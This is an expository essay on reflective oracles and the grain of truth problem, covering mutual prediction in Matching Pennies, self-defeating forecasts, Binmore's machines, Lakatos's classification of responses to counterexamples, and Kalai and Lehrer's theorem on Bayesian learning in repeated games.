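# Reflective oracles, the grain of truth problem and restricting the class of agents

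## Why two players cannot simply compute each other

Reflective oracles are a device from mathematical logic and game theory for describing agents that reason about one another and the rest of their world. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) introduced them in *Reflective Oracles* to remove a contradiction that arises if two agents can each predict the other exactly, since one of them could always do the opposite of what the other predicted. The grain of truth problem, an older problem about learning, is to find a large class of strategies such that, when an agent is unsure which strategy in the class it faces, its best response is also in the class. The contradiction about prediction is a large part of why such classes are hard to find.

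### Games, beliefs and machines

In game theory, a game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes the field as the study of how the interacting choices of rational players produce outcomes, including outcomes that none of them intended. In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second player wins it if they differ.

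A policy, which game theorists more often call a strategy, is a rule that gives a probability for each action after each possible history of play. Matching Pennies has only one round, so there is no history and a policy is just the probability of playing heads. "Always heads" is a pure policy, and "heads with probability 0.7, otherwise tails" is a mixed one.

A best reply is a policy with the highest expected payoff against what the other players do. If the opponent plays heads with probability 0.7, the first player wins 70 cents on average by playing heads and 30 cents by playing tails, so heads is the best reply.

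A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, each a best reply to the others. Matching Pennies has exactly one. Let p be the first player's probability of heads and q the second player's. If q is above 1/2, the first player's only best reply is p = 1, and the second player's only best reply to that is q = 0, a contradiction. If q is below 1/2, the same steps lead to p = 0 and then q = 1, again a contradiction. So q must be 1/2, and the same argument starting from p shows that p must be 1/2. When both are 1/2, neither player can gain by changing policy, because each wins half the time whatever they play.

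A prior is the set of probabilities that a player gives to the possible hypotheses before seeing any play. Suppose the first player thinks it equally likely that the opponent always plays heads and that the opponent flips a fair coin. One round of heads raises the probability of "always heads" from 1/2 to 2/3, three rounds raise it to 8/9, and a single tails sends it to zero. An opponent who strictly alternates would end up filed as a coin-flipper, however long the pattern went on, because updating cannot add a hypothesis that the prior left out. (Whether players who learn over many rounds come to predict each other is a question that economists took up in earnest from 1993.)

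A Turing machine is an idealised computer program. A head with finitely many internal states moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. One simple machine adds one to a number written in tally marks by moving right past the marks, writing one more and halting. Another keeps moving right and never halts. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any machine and an input, and carries out that machine's steps on the input, so it gives the same answer whenever that machine gives one.

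No Turing machine can determine in every case whether another will halt. Textbooks usually credit this result to Alan Turing. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) accepts the credit with qualifications, since Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor the familiar self-referential proof. An oracle is an imaginary attachment that gives a machine the answer to a fixed kind of question in one step, even when no program could compute it. For instance, a machine with a halting oracle can submit the description of a machine that moves right for ever and get back "does not halt".

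### Two programs with each other's source code

Suppose two Turing machines, A and B, play Matching Pennies. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. Both are deterministic, both can compute for as long as they like, and each has the other's full source code. These conditions make explicit what classical decision theory assumes. Fallenstein and colleagues describe the theory's ideal reasoner as able to deduce the outcome of each available action in any given possible world. If that world contains an opponent, the reasoner must also deduce the opponent's move.

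The programs themselves can exist without paradox. In his recursion theorem of 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene proved that for any computation on program texts, there is a program that performs it on its own text. Such a program can store a passage of itself twice, once as instructions and once as data, so that the instructions can rebuild the full text from the data.

Since A is deterministic, it plays either heads or tails. If A plays heads, B predicts this and plays tails. But A predicts B's tails, and its best reply is tails, so A does not play heads. If A plays tails, B predicts this and plays heads, A predicts that, and its best reply is heads. If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails, and a and b are the moves of A and B, then perfect prediction with best replies requires a = b and b = 1 − a. This gives a = 1 − a, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. The number 1/2 does satisfy it, which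 hints at why random answers turned out in 2015 to avoid this contradiction.

The contradiction depends on both players being perfect predictors. If A is the program "play heads", B can read it, play tails and win every time. The contradiction also depends on the game's payoffs. If both players win when the pennies agree, the two conditions become a = b and b = a, which hold when both play heads or both play tails.

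The obvious way to predict an opponent's move, running the opponent's code, fails even in this friendlier game. To find B's move, A simulates B, which simulates A, which simulates B again, and no level ever returns an answer. Counting steps also shows that this fails. A machine that runs the whole of another machine's computation takes more steps than that machine, so A would have to run longer than B, and B longer than A. Matching Pennies therefore has two separate problems: no pair of moves is consistent, and the natural procedure for finding one never ends.

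If we handle the endless simulation by assigning a move to any machine that never answers, the choice of that move decides who wins, even though it is not part of Matching Pennies. Suppose such a machine counts as having played heads. Then A cannot lose if its program simulates B's response to A's own code and copies the result. A matches any answer B gives, and if B never answers, neither does A, so both count as having played heads and A still wins. If the rule were instead heads for A and tails for B, B could not lose with a program that simulates A's response to B's own code and reverses the result.

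A halting oracle would let the players predict any ordinary Turing machine, but not each other. To learn whether a machine M plays heads without risking an endless simulation, a player can ask the oracle about a second machine that runs M and halts exactly when M plays heads. But players who consult the oracle are no longer ordinary Turing machines, and the oracle covers only ordinary ones. Suppose some program P, using the oracle, could predict the move of every program that uses the oracle. Then a program D could run P on D's own code and play the opposite of what P predicts, so P would be wrong about D.

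This diagonal argument works regardless of which questions the oracle can answer. The same is true for halting. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* observes that the problem can be posed for essentially any notion of computability, including oracle machines. A stronger oracle that covers machines with a halting oracle would help a player predict opponents who have only a halting oracle, but two players with the stronger oracle would again be unable to compute each other, and the same would happen with each stronger oracle after that.

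Letting the programs flip coins does not help by itself either. Suppose P predicts each program's probability of playing heads. D can run P on D's own code, then play tails if the predicted probability is 1/2 or more and heads otherwise. D then plays heads with probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so P is wrong again.

Classical game theorists let players choose mixed policies, and the contradiction disappears if both play heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues object that the description of a game in this approach has to list every player as a special object, whereas a real player is a physical thing in the world, like a rock or a cloud. The equilibrium at 1/2 is stable once both players are in it, but calculating a best reply does not seem to lead either player there. A player who predicts that the opponent will play heads with probability exactly 1/2 wins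 equally often with either action, and so has no reason to flip a fair coin rather than always play heads.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves, 1928 and 1954

Economists met a version of this difficulty before Turing machines existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, published *Wirtschaftsprognose*, a book on economic forecasting. In it he dismissed the Harvard Economic Service's curves on the ground that an economy is too complex for regular patterns. He also made a more radical argument of principle, that once people widely accept a forecast, they react to it in ways that make it false.

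Morgenstern illustrated the point with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes can take the train to Dover or get off at an earlier station, and the criminal Moriarty is trying to catch him. If Holmes plans to go to Dover, Moriarty will go there too. Holmes foresees this and decides to get off early. Moriarty foresees that as well, which makes Dover the better choice for Holmes again, and the reasoning continues without end. This is Matching Pennies, with Moriarty as the player who wins on a match.

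Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, replied by studying forecasts of a commodity's price, and Herbert Simon replied the same year by studying the effect of election polls on elections. Accounts differ a little on whom they were answering. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, names Morgenstern, while Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points to the debate that followed Robert Merton's 1948 work on self-fulfilling prophecies. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon all accepted that publishing a prediction changes the outcome, and asked whether some prediction could allow for its own effect.

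Suppose P is the public prediction and R(P) is the outcome after people hear it. A correct public prediction is a number P* with R(P*) = P*, called a fixed point of R. Palacio-Vera explains that, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, P* exists if the outcome is bounded and R is continuous. The proof is short for a single number between 0 and 1. The difference R(P) − P is at least zero at P = 0 and at most zero at P = 1, so, because it is continuous, it must equal zero for some P from 0 to 1.

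In a hypothetical election, a candidate's supporters relax when the polls look good, so if a pollster predicts a vote share P, the candidate gets R(P) = 0.75 − 0.5P. If the pollster predicts 60 per cent, the candidate gets 45 per cent, but a prediction of 50 per cent is correct because the candidate then gets 50 per cent.

For markets and electorates, this answers much of Morgenstern's argument. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that most self-defeating public predictions have at least one correct alternative. But proving that P* exists does not give the forecaster a way to find it. The forecaster must also know R, which depends on how far people believe the forecaster. Palacio-Vera notes that there is a different P* for every degree of belief, and that forecasters may never learn which one applies. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*,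 extended the question to a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

There can also be more than one correct prediction. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes the probability of success 0.1, and announcing 0.9 makes it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 is also correct, but that solution is unstable. The fixed-point condition doesn't determine which of the three to announce, so whoever issues the forecast also influences the start-up's chance of success by choosing one.

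With Holmes and Moriarty the 1954 argument breaks down earlier, at the continuity condition. Let P be the announced probability that Holmes goes to Dover. If Holmes goes there when P is below 1/2 and gets off early otherwise, R jumps from 1 to 0 at the halfway mark and never equals P. Large populations smooth out such jumps, because different people change their minds at different values of P. (Votes still come in whole numbers, so continuity is an idealisation even there, but a mild one.)

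The results of Palacio-Vera's own model depend on a crowd of very many people, each too small to affect the total. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite. With a significant share of hermits, a correct public prediction is possible whenever a correct private one (one the forecaster keeps quiet) is possible. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can come true even where no correct private one was available. Matching Pennies has one tracker and one hermit, neither of them negligible, and both are also forecasters. In the 1954 models, the forecaster stands outside the market, and nobody inside it tries to forecast the forecast.

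### Binmore's machines, 1987

Binmore's *Modeling Rational Players* (1987) considers the case in which every player is a forecaster. At the time, Binmore could name at least ten rival notions of equilibrium with a serious claim to be the right one for games in which a move can convey information to the other players. Binmore responded in part by examining how a rational player reaches a decision. In a passage that Amadae quotes from *Essays on the Foundations of Game Theory*, Binmore says that a rational decision process includes all the reasoning between the stimulus and the choice. Binmore took this reasoning to be essentially algorithmic, which makes a programmed computing machine the natural model of a rational player.

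Binmore then supposed that the machines exchange their Gödel numbers before play begins. A Gödel number is an integer that encodes a machine's complete description, so a perfectly rational machine should be able to use these numbers to predict the others. Binmore held that a universal Turing machine can do this, but that it cannot, in words that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

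The distinction between a spectator and a participant is the lasting part of this argument. A third machine outside the game can run A and B and report their moves, provided they make any. If they never halt, a universal machine simulating them also runs forever and never reports that fact, so Binmore slightly overstated what even a spectator can do. A participant's prediction, by contrast, helps determine its own move, which its opponent is trying to predict.

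Binmore's sentence is too strong as a claim about all machines in all games, though, because a program can recognise an opponent by its text without running it. In the friendlier game, where both players win when the pennies agree, a program could follow the rule "play heads if the opponent's code is identical to mine, otherwise tails". Two copies of it halt at once, each has a correct basis for expecting heads from the other, and both take part in the game. Against any other program, it plays tails as a guess. This approach fails in Matching Pennies, since two copies of one deterministic program make the same move and the second player always loses.

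Binmore's argument leaves open whether agents of equal power can model each other consistently. The 1954 theorem gives some reason to hope they can, if something in the set-up can be made to vary continuously instead of taking only the two values that Matching Pennies allows. The self-recognising program raises a different worry. It succeeds because it has only one predictable opponent, much as the default rule succeeded by adding a stipulation that decided the game. A solution that restricts the agents or the oracle may no longer answer the original question. Mathematicians have long had disputes of this kind, and Binmore's bibliography lists the classic study of them, Imre Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976).

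## How Lakatos classified responses to counterexamples

Mathematicians respond in several ways when someone finds a counterexample to a result they thought they had proved. *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (Lakatos, 1963) is the first of four papers that classify these responses. In the papers, a teacher and pupils argue about a single theorem, while footnotes record which real mathematicians held each view. The 1976 book, published after Lakatos's death, adds material from his doctoral thesis. Two programs playing Matching Pennies are a counterexample to the idea that an ideal reasoner can deduce every opponent's move, so the same questions arise about attempts to rescue that idea.

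### Euler's formula and Cauchy's proof

A polyhedron is, roughly, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. In 1750 Leonhard Euler noticed the relation V − E + F = 2 between the numbers of corners, or vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F). A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, and a pyramid on a square base gives 5 − 8 + 5 = 2.

The teacher in the dialogue presents a proof based on one that Augustin-Louis Cauchy gave in 1811. The teacher imagines the surface as thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. This removes only a face, so the flat network should have V − E + F = 1. For the cube, this is 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Next, the teacher draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, which leaves the total unchanged. The cube's five remaining squares become ten triangles, with 8 − 17 + 10 = 1. Finally, the teacher removes the triangles one at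 a time, working from the outside in a suitable order. Each removal takes away either a face and an edge, or a face, two edges and a vertex, and neither changes the total. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the flat network's total was also 1.

In 1812–13, Simon Lhuilier published two counterexamples to Euler's conjecture that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube with a cubic hollow inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and a picture frame made of four pieces with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. In Lakatos's dialogue, one pupil proposes to give up the conjecture, which Lakatos calls the method of surrender. The teacher refuses, because a proof that fails to establish its conclusion may still contain something worth knowing.

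### Denying that the counterexample is one

Monster-barring rejects a counterexample by denying that it is a polyhedron. A pupil called Delta says that a polyhedron is a surface, not a solid, so the hollow cube is two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each satisfies the formula. Another pupil then joins two tetrahedra along an edge, which makes a single surface with 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta replies that exactly two faces must meet at each edge of a polyhedron, whereas four meet at the shared one. Delta also requires that through any point in space some plane must cut the polyhedron in a single polygon. This excludes the picture frame, because every plane through a point in its hole cuts it in two polygons. The mathematician Ernest de Jonquières used this argument in 1890, and Lakatos points out that it also excludes some solids with no hole.

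Each definition deals with the latest counterexample, but nobody has checked whether the proof works for the objects that remain. In the extreme case, one could define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2, which would make the theorem true by definition but uninformative. Ludwig Schläfli came close to this in 1852, when he said a star-shaped solid was not a genuine polyhedron because it broke the formula. *Mathematical Monsters* (2019) compares monster-barring to the "no true Scotsman" move, in which a speaker protects a generalisation about Scotsmen by denying that the exceptions are true Scotsmen.

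Monster-adjustment accepts the object as a polyhedron but counts its parts differently. Schläfli's star has twelve five-pointed stars as faces, which gives 12 − 30 + 12 = −6. But if we count each visible triangle as a face, there are 60 faces and the result is 32 − 90 + 60 = 2. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) distinguishes monster-barring, which redefines the central concept that sets the range of the theorem (here "polyhedron"), from monster-adjustment, which redefines a concept used in defining the central one (here "face"). Both ways of counting the star are legitimate, so the adjuster still needs a reason for admitting only the one that agrees with Euler's formula.

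### Restricting the theorem

Exception-barring accepts that the counterexample is genuine and restricts the theorem to exclude it. The simplest way is piecemeal exclusion. After seeing the hollow cube and the picture frame, a pupil claims the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. The teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, and the pupil adds "or multiple structure". Similarly, in the actual history, Lhuilier thought his list of exceptions was complete, but Johann Hessel noticed the joined tetrahedra twenty years later.

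The pupil then tries a strategic withdrawal to a domain that looks safe as a whole, claiming the formula only for convex polyhedra, which have no dents or holes. This excludes more than it needs to. A cube with a shallow pyramid-shaped dent in one face is not convex, but it still satisfies the formula, since 9 − 16 + 9 = 2. Adrien-Marie Legendre made the same withdrawal in a note in small print, although his own proof also covered many dented polyhedra. Lakatos's teacher objects that neither version of exception-barring makes real use of the proof, so neither can explain why the formula holds where it does.

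Lemma-incorporation begins by finding which lemma the counterexample breaks, where a lemma is a smaller claim on which the proof depends. We cannot stretch the picture frame flat after removing a face, because it has a hole. The teacher therefore keeps the proof and makes this step a condition of the theorem. The formula now holds for "simple" polyhedra, those that can be stretched flat after losing a face. This condition also excludes the hollow cube and the joined tetrahedra, though the teacher found it by looking only at the frame.

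Another counterexample, a small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face, breaks a different step of the proof. It gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. The solid is simple, but the exposed part of the large cube's top is a ring-shaped face, and one new edge drawn across a ring does not divide it in two. One pupil suggests requiring all faces to be triangles, which would exclude the ordinary cube. The teacher reads the proof more carefully and requires only that any diagonal cut a face into two pieces. He calls such faces simply connected. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected.

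The philosopher Gregory Currie puts the change in logical form. The conjecture was ∀x(Px → Qx), that everything with property P (being a polyhedron) has property Q (satisfying the formula). The theorem is ∀x(P′x → Qx), where P′ combines the premises of the proof. Sometimes a counterexample refutes the theorem while satisfying every listed premise. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no vertices, so it gives 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. It trivially satisfies the condition on diagonals, because without vertices it has no diagonals. Currie explains that in such a case the proof must contain a hidden lemma, which has to be added as a condition. Requiring edges to end in vertices is enough to exclude the cylinder.

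The new condition has to come from the proof, though. "All polyhedra have at least 17 edges" would also exclude the cylinder, as a pupil points out, but it has nothing to do with why the formula holds and would exclude the cube too.

### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's second main case concerns continuous functions, whose graphs, roughly, have no jumps. A sequence of functions f₁, f₂, f₃, … converges pointwise to f if, at each x, the values fₙ(x) get as close to f(x) as we like, and stay that close, once n is large enough. In 1821 Cauchy argued in effect that if every fₙ is continuous, then f is continuous too. (He stated this for infinite series, whose partial sums form such a sequence.)

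nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, gives a simple counterexample. Let fₙ(x) = xⁿ for x between 0 and 1. Each of these functions is continuous. As n grows, xⁿ shrinks to 0 for every x below 1 but stays at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump.

To find the step that fails, suppose we want to show that f is continuous at x. We need |f(x+h) − f(x)| to be small whenever h is small enough, and it is at most

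|f(x+h) − fₙ(x+h)| + |fₙ(x+h) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − f(x)|.

A large n makes the third term small. With that n fixed, a small h makes the second term small, because fₙ is continuous. But the first term is small only if n is also large enough at the point x+h, and we chose n before h. In the counterexample, the n needed to bring xⁿ below 0.1 grows from 22 at x = 0.9 to 230 at x = 0.99 and 2,302 at x = 0.999, so no single n works for every point near 1.

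The proof can be repaired by requiring the sequence to converge uniformly, which means that for every ε > 0 there is a single N such that |fₙ(x) − f(x)| < ε for all n ≥ N and all x. In the inequality |f(x+h) − f(x)| ≤ |f(x+h) − fₙ(x+h)| + |fₙ(x+h) − fₙ(x)| + |fₙ(x) − f(x)|, we can then choose n so that the first and third terms on the right are less than ε/3 whatever h is. Since fₙ is continuous, the second term is also less than ε/3 when h is small enough. The sum is then less than ε, so the limit is continuous.

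Niels Henrik Abel had met the difficulty in 1826 and withdrew to power series, a class of functions for which he thought the theorem safe. Philipp Seidel found the guilty step in 1847, and Lakatos credits him with first stating the rule that a counterexample should send us back to the proof for a missing lemma. (Historians disagree about whether Cauchy himself was wrong, since he reasoned with infinitely small quantities and may have meant a stronger kind of convergence.)

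Lakatos calls "uniformly convergent" and "simple" proof-generated concepts. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, notes that Lakatos never says exactly what this means, since every definition ends up in some proof. She takes him to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a particular conjecture they value. The definitions produced by monster-barring, exception-barring and monster-adjustment do not come from a proof. She agrees with Lakatos that this makes them worse responses to a counterexample, because it remains unclear whether the conjecture is true under the new definition.

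### Who changes the meaning of the words

A pupil accuses Delta of contracting the concept of a polyhedron with every new definition, and Delta answers that the critics are expanding it. Late in the dialogue, a pupil called Pi takes Delta's side. Pi argues that when Euler stated his formula, people used "polyhedron" for convex solids and a few slightly dented ones, and the formula is true of all of those. A careless definition, "a solid whose surface consists of polygonal faces", let in objects that nobody had in mind. By holding the defenders to that definition, the critics widened the term, which Lakatos calls concept-stretching. In Pi's view, Delta's ever longer definitions kept the original concept fixed and looked like contractions only because everyone else's concept had grown.

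Critics usually make the charge of narrowing, and they have to show that the term used to cover more. The charge of stretching usually comes from defenders, who mean that the counterexample refutes a claim nobody made. A defender can be right about this without settling much, because stretching a term often helps mathematics. Someone who kept to the old meaning of "polyhedron" would have found no flaw in Cauchy's proof, and would never have learned that it depends on the absence of holes and ring-shaped faces.

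Defenders can stretch terms too. Louis Poinsot redefined "convex" in 1809 so that it included star-shaped solids. Lemma-incorporation widens a concept as well as restricting it. Cauchy's argument also works on a globe with countries drawn on it, provided no country or sea is ring-shaped, but nobody before Cauchy would have called a globe a polyhedron. Pi concludes that the improved theorem is no longer about polyhedra, and that the old problem has disappeared along with the old concept. This is more serious than narrowing a concept if the old problem was the one people wanted solved.

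There must be some limit on how far critics can stretch the meaning of terms. A sceptical pupil "refutes" 2 + 2 = 4 by putting two two-pound articles in a one-pound box, which gives a total of five pounds. He says any statement is true if its terms are read narrowly enough and false if they are read widely enough. Another pupil answers that we should let critics stretch some terms and not others, but the dialogue ends without a rule for choosing which.

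### Four tests for a restriction

Lakatos gives no checklist for judging a restriction, but his examples suggest four questions.

1. Does the restriction come from a proof step that failed? This is what separates "simple" from "without tunnels". But a condition can come from the proof and still be useless. At one stage the teacher proposes to remove the triangles "in such a way that V − E + F does not alter", and a pupil agrees that if we do this, V − E + F will not alter. We must be able to check the condition without already knowing the conclusion.

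2. Can we state it without naming the counterexample? A list of banned shapes fails, and so does a definition that mentions the formula itself. Passing is easy, however, since the 17-edge rule also passes.

3. How much of the original domain does it remove? An early version of Cauchy's proof assumed that removing any triangle from the flat network takes away at least one edge. A triangle in the middle of the cube's network refutes this, although the cube obeys Euler's formula. Making the assumption a condition would leave a theorem about the tetrahedron alone. The better response was to correct the step by choosing which triangle to remove.

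4. Does the new concept yield results it was not made for? *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) quotes his advice to look for the new concept in the proofs of other theorems, where it may lie "at the crossroads of different proofs". Uniform convergence passes easily. For instance, it guarantees that the area under fₙ, over an interval of finite length, approaches the area under f. Pointwise convergence does not, since a spike of height 2n on a base of width 1/n can shrink to zero at every point while its area stays at 1.

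| Restriction | From a failed step? | Stated without the counterexample? | What it loses | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cavities, tunnels or multiple structure | No | No | Some polyhedra with tunnels that obey the formula | Few |
| Convex | No | Yes | Dented polyhedra | Many, elsewhere in geometry |
| At least 17 edges | No | Yes | The cube, among others | None |
| Simple, with simply connected faces | Yes | Yes | Some polyhedra with tunnels that obey the formula | Maps on a globe |
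| Uniform convergence | Yes | Yes | Some sequences whose limits are continuous anyway | Areas and integrals |

The tests can give different results. Convexity is one of the most useful ideas in geometry, but Cauchy's proof doesn't use it. A restriction that passes the first test may still be needed only for one proof, not for the result. Joseph Gergonne proved Euler's formula by imagining that one face is transparent and that an eye outside comes close enough to it to see the inside of all the other faces. His proof needs a face from which the whole interior is visible, but Cauchy's does not. Cauchy's conditions are not necessary for the formula either. A picture frame whose front and back are each a single ring-shaped face violates both conditions, yet it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 10 faces, and 16 − 24 + 10 = 2.

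The best outcome in the dialogue is a theorem that explains the counterexamples. Two polyhedra that obey the formula have a combined V − E + F of 4. If they are glued together along two pairs of matching faces, each gluing removes two faces and as many vertices as edges, so the total falls to 0. Gluing two blocks bent into half-frames at both ends in this way makes the mitred picture frame. Each further tunnel lowers the total by 2, so a polyhedron with t tunnels and no ring-shaped faces or other complications has V − E + F = 2 − 2t, which covers the frame as the case t = 1.

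### Criticism of the scheme

The labels are easiest to apply in hindsight. Delta's claim that a polyhedron is a surface began as monster-barring, but Lakatos records that mathematicians later adopted it for good reasons, when theories of surfaces replaced theories of solids. Hidden lemmas are hard to classify for the same reason. After the cylinder appears, a pupil says that the missing condition was in the proof all along, and another accuses him of rewriting history. It is hard to see how the first pupil's defence differs from Delta's "I meant". The reply in the dialogue is that a hidden lemma must fit the idea of the proof, while Delta's clauses need only fit the counterexample.

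Werndl notes that different arguments can justify the same definition in different ways. A label like "monster-barring" can therefore apply to the argument someone gives at a certain time, and someone may later find a better argument for the definition. This answers the complaint about hindsight, because we can judge the reasons offered for a restriction today. But we cannot tell from those reasons whether the restriction will turn out to be a good one.

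The boundaries between the methods are also less sharp than the names suggest. A pupil in the dialogue describes a range of exception-barrers, from those who never look at the proof to those who analyse it so carefully that their method becomes lemma-incorporation. The teacher sees nothing wrong with starting from a safe domain, proving the theorem there, and then checking which assumptions the proof used. A strategic withdrawal is therefore a fault only if people stop there. *Mathematical Monsters* discusses whether monster-barring has to involve an emotional reaction such as disgust. It seems better to ignore emotion when judging a restriction, since a calm redefinition can be just as arbitrary as an emotional one.

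In the dialogue, Pi's account of what "polyhedron" originally meant overlooks the star-shaped solids that Johannes Kepler described in 1619. Lakatos admits in a footnote that the account is historically false, but adds that this "should not worry us". The error matters a little, because the charge of stretching the concept depends on what people meant by the word at the time.

Other critics question how widely the scheme applies. Werndl cites Mary Leng's objection that counterexamples did not drive twentieth-century mathematics, though they may have driven older mathematics. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* says that the method poorly describes recent discussions about how to generalise the notion of a smooth space. David Corfield makes a related claim, that Lakatos never meant his account to cover established modern mathematics. Werndl replies that Lakatos applied it to a twentieth-century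 definition of measurable sets.

Her own objection is that there are good reasons for a definition besides its role in a proof. In a study of ergodic theory, which examines the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems, she found three other kinds of justification for definitions of randomness. One is that a definition captures an idea that predates the mathematics and is valuable for describing the natural world. A restriction on agents could likewise be reasonable because it describes the agents we care about, even if no proof required it.

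## When Bayesian players learn to predict each other, 1993 to 2009

Binmore's machines had to predict each other before they moved. In the 1990s economists studied an easier task, in which players repeat the same game with each other and learn from what they see. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that such players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs are compatible with what the others do. Much of the later work is about whether rational players can meet this condition.

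### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In the theorem, finitely many players repeat a game with finitely many actions forever, and everyone sees all the actions after each round. Players know their own payoffs but need not know anyone else's. They discount future payoffs, so a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now if the discount factor is 0.9. Each player has a prior over the others' policies, treats the policies of different opponents as independent, updates by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply to the resulting beliefs.

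The remaining condition is that a player's beliefs rule out nothing that can happen. Let μ be the true probability distribution over infinite histories, given the players' actual policies, and let μᵢ be the distribution that player i expects, given i's own policy and beliefs about the others. The theorem requires μ to be absolutely continuous with respect to μᵢ, which means that any set of histories with probability zero under μᵢ also has probability zero under μ.

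Under these conditions, for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which each player's probabilities for all future events are within ε of the true ones, and play is within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is a grain of truth, where player i's prior gives some weight α > 0 to the others' actual policies. Then μᵢ(h) ≥ αμ(h) for every finite history h, and this limits how wrong the player can be. Let Dₜ be the relative entropy between the true distribution of play in round t and the player's forecast, a measure of error that is zero only when the two agree. The expected errors over T rounds add up to

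E[D₁ + … + D_T] = E[ln(μ(h)/μᵢ(h))] ≤ ln(1/α),

where h is the history of those T rounds. The bound does not grow with T. If α is one in a thousand, it is about 6.9. A forecast that is wrong by ten percentage points or more costs at least 0.02 (by Pinsker's inequality), so the player can expect at most about 345 such rounds, however long the game lasts.

Absolute continuity alone doesn't give such a count, but a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 shows that the forecasts still converge. As the history grows, the ratio μ(h)/μᵢ(h) converges to a finite positive limit. If the two distributions still disagreed noticeably about some future event, observing whether it happened would move the ratio again.

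Accurate forecasts alone do not give an equilibrium, because players see only the moves that people make and can stay wrong for ever about how others would respond to a move that nobody tries. Kalai and Lehrer deal with this by altering the policies in their analysis. With two players, they replace what each player would do after histories that never occur with what the other believes that player would do. This leaves actual play unchanged and makes each policy close to a best reply to the other. The players therefore end up behaving as if they were in an equilibrium, although their real policies may not form one. The condition on independent beliefs matters here because the policies in a Nash equilibrium are independent.

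Absolute continuity is sufficient for good forecasts but not necessary. Suppose the opponent plays heads with probability 0.7 in every round, and the player knows the probability is fixed but considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The long-run share of heads is certain to be exactly 0.7, but the player's prior gives that event probability zero. Even so, after k heads in n rounds the player forecasts heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which approaches 0.7.

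### A class that works, and one addition that breaks it

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their condition with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let the discount factor be 0.9.

For t = 0, 1, 2, … or ∞, the policy gₜ cooperates for t rounds and then defects forever. If anyone defects earlier, it defects from the next round on. The policy g∞, usually known as the grim trigger, never defects first.

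Suppose the opponent cooperates now and will either defect from the next round on, with probability q, or cooperate for as long as you do. If you defect now, you get 5 and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If you cooperate until the opponent defects, there are two cases. An opponent who defects next round leaves you with 3, then 0, then 1 for ever, which is worth 3 + 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 11.1. An opponent who keeps cooperating gives you 3 for ever, worth 30. Cooperating is therefore worth 11.1q + 30(1 − q), and defecting now beats it once q exceeds 16/18.9, or about 0.85. (Waiting one round and then defecting is worth 12q + 15.6(1 − q), which is less than 14 for any q above 0.45, so it does not affect the threshold.)

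For any prior over this class, some best reply is also in the class. After anyone has defected, every policy in the class defects for ever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, both players have always cooperated, so a player only has to decide when to defect first, if at all. The policy gₜ defects first in round t + 1, and g∞ never defects first. If both players give some weight to every policy in the class, both have a grain of truth, and they end up either cooperating for ever or, after some finite time, defecting for ever. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. If each player thinks it likely enough that the other is about to defect, both will defect immediately.

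*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this class stops working if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's previous move. Because tit-for-tat forgives, a player can do better by defecting once and then testing whether the opponent will return to cooperation. Suppose the opponent will defect from the next round on with probability 0.8, and will otherwise play tit-for-tat.

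| Your plan | Against defection from next round | Against tit-for-tat | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for ever | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Cooperate now, then defect for ever | 12 | 15.6 | 12.7 |
| Cooperate until the opponent defects | 11.1 | 30 | 14.9 |
| Defect once, cooperate twice, then continue only if the opponent has cooperated again | 12.3 | 29.3 | 15.7 |

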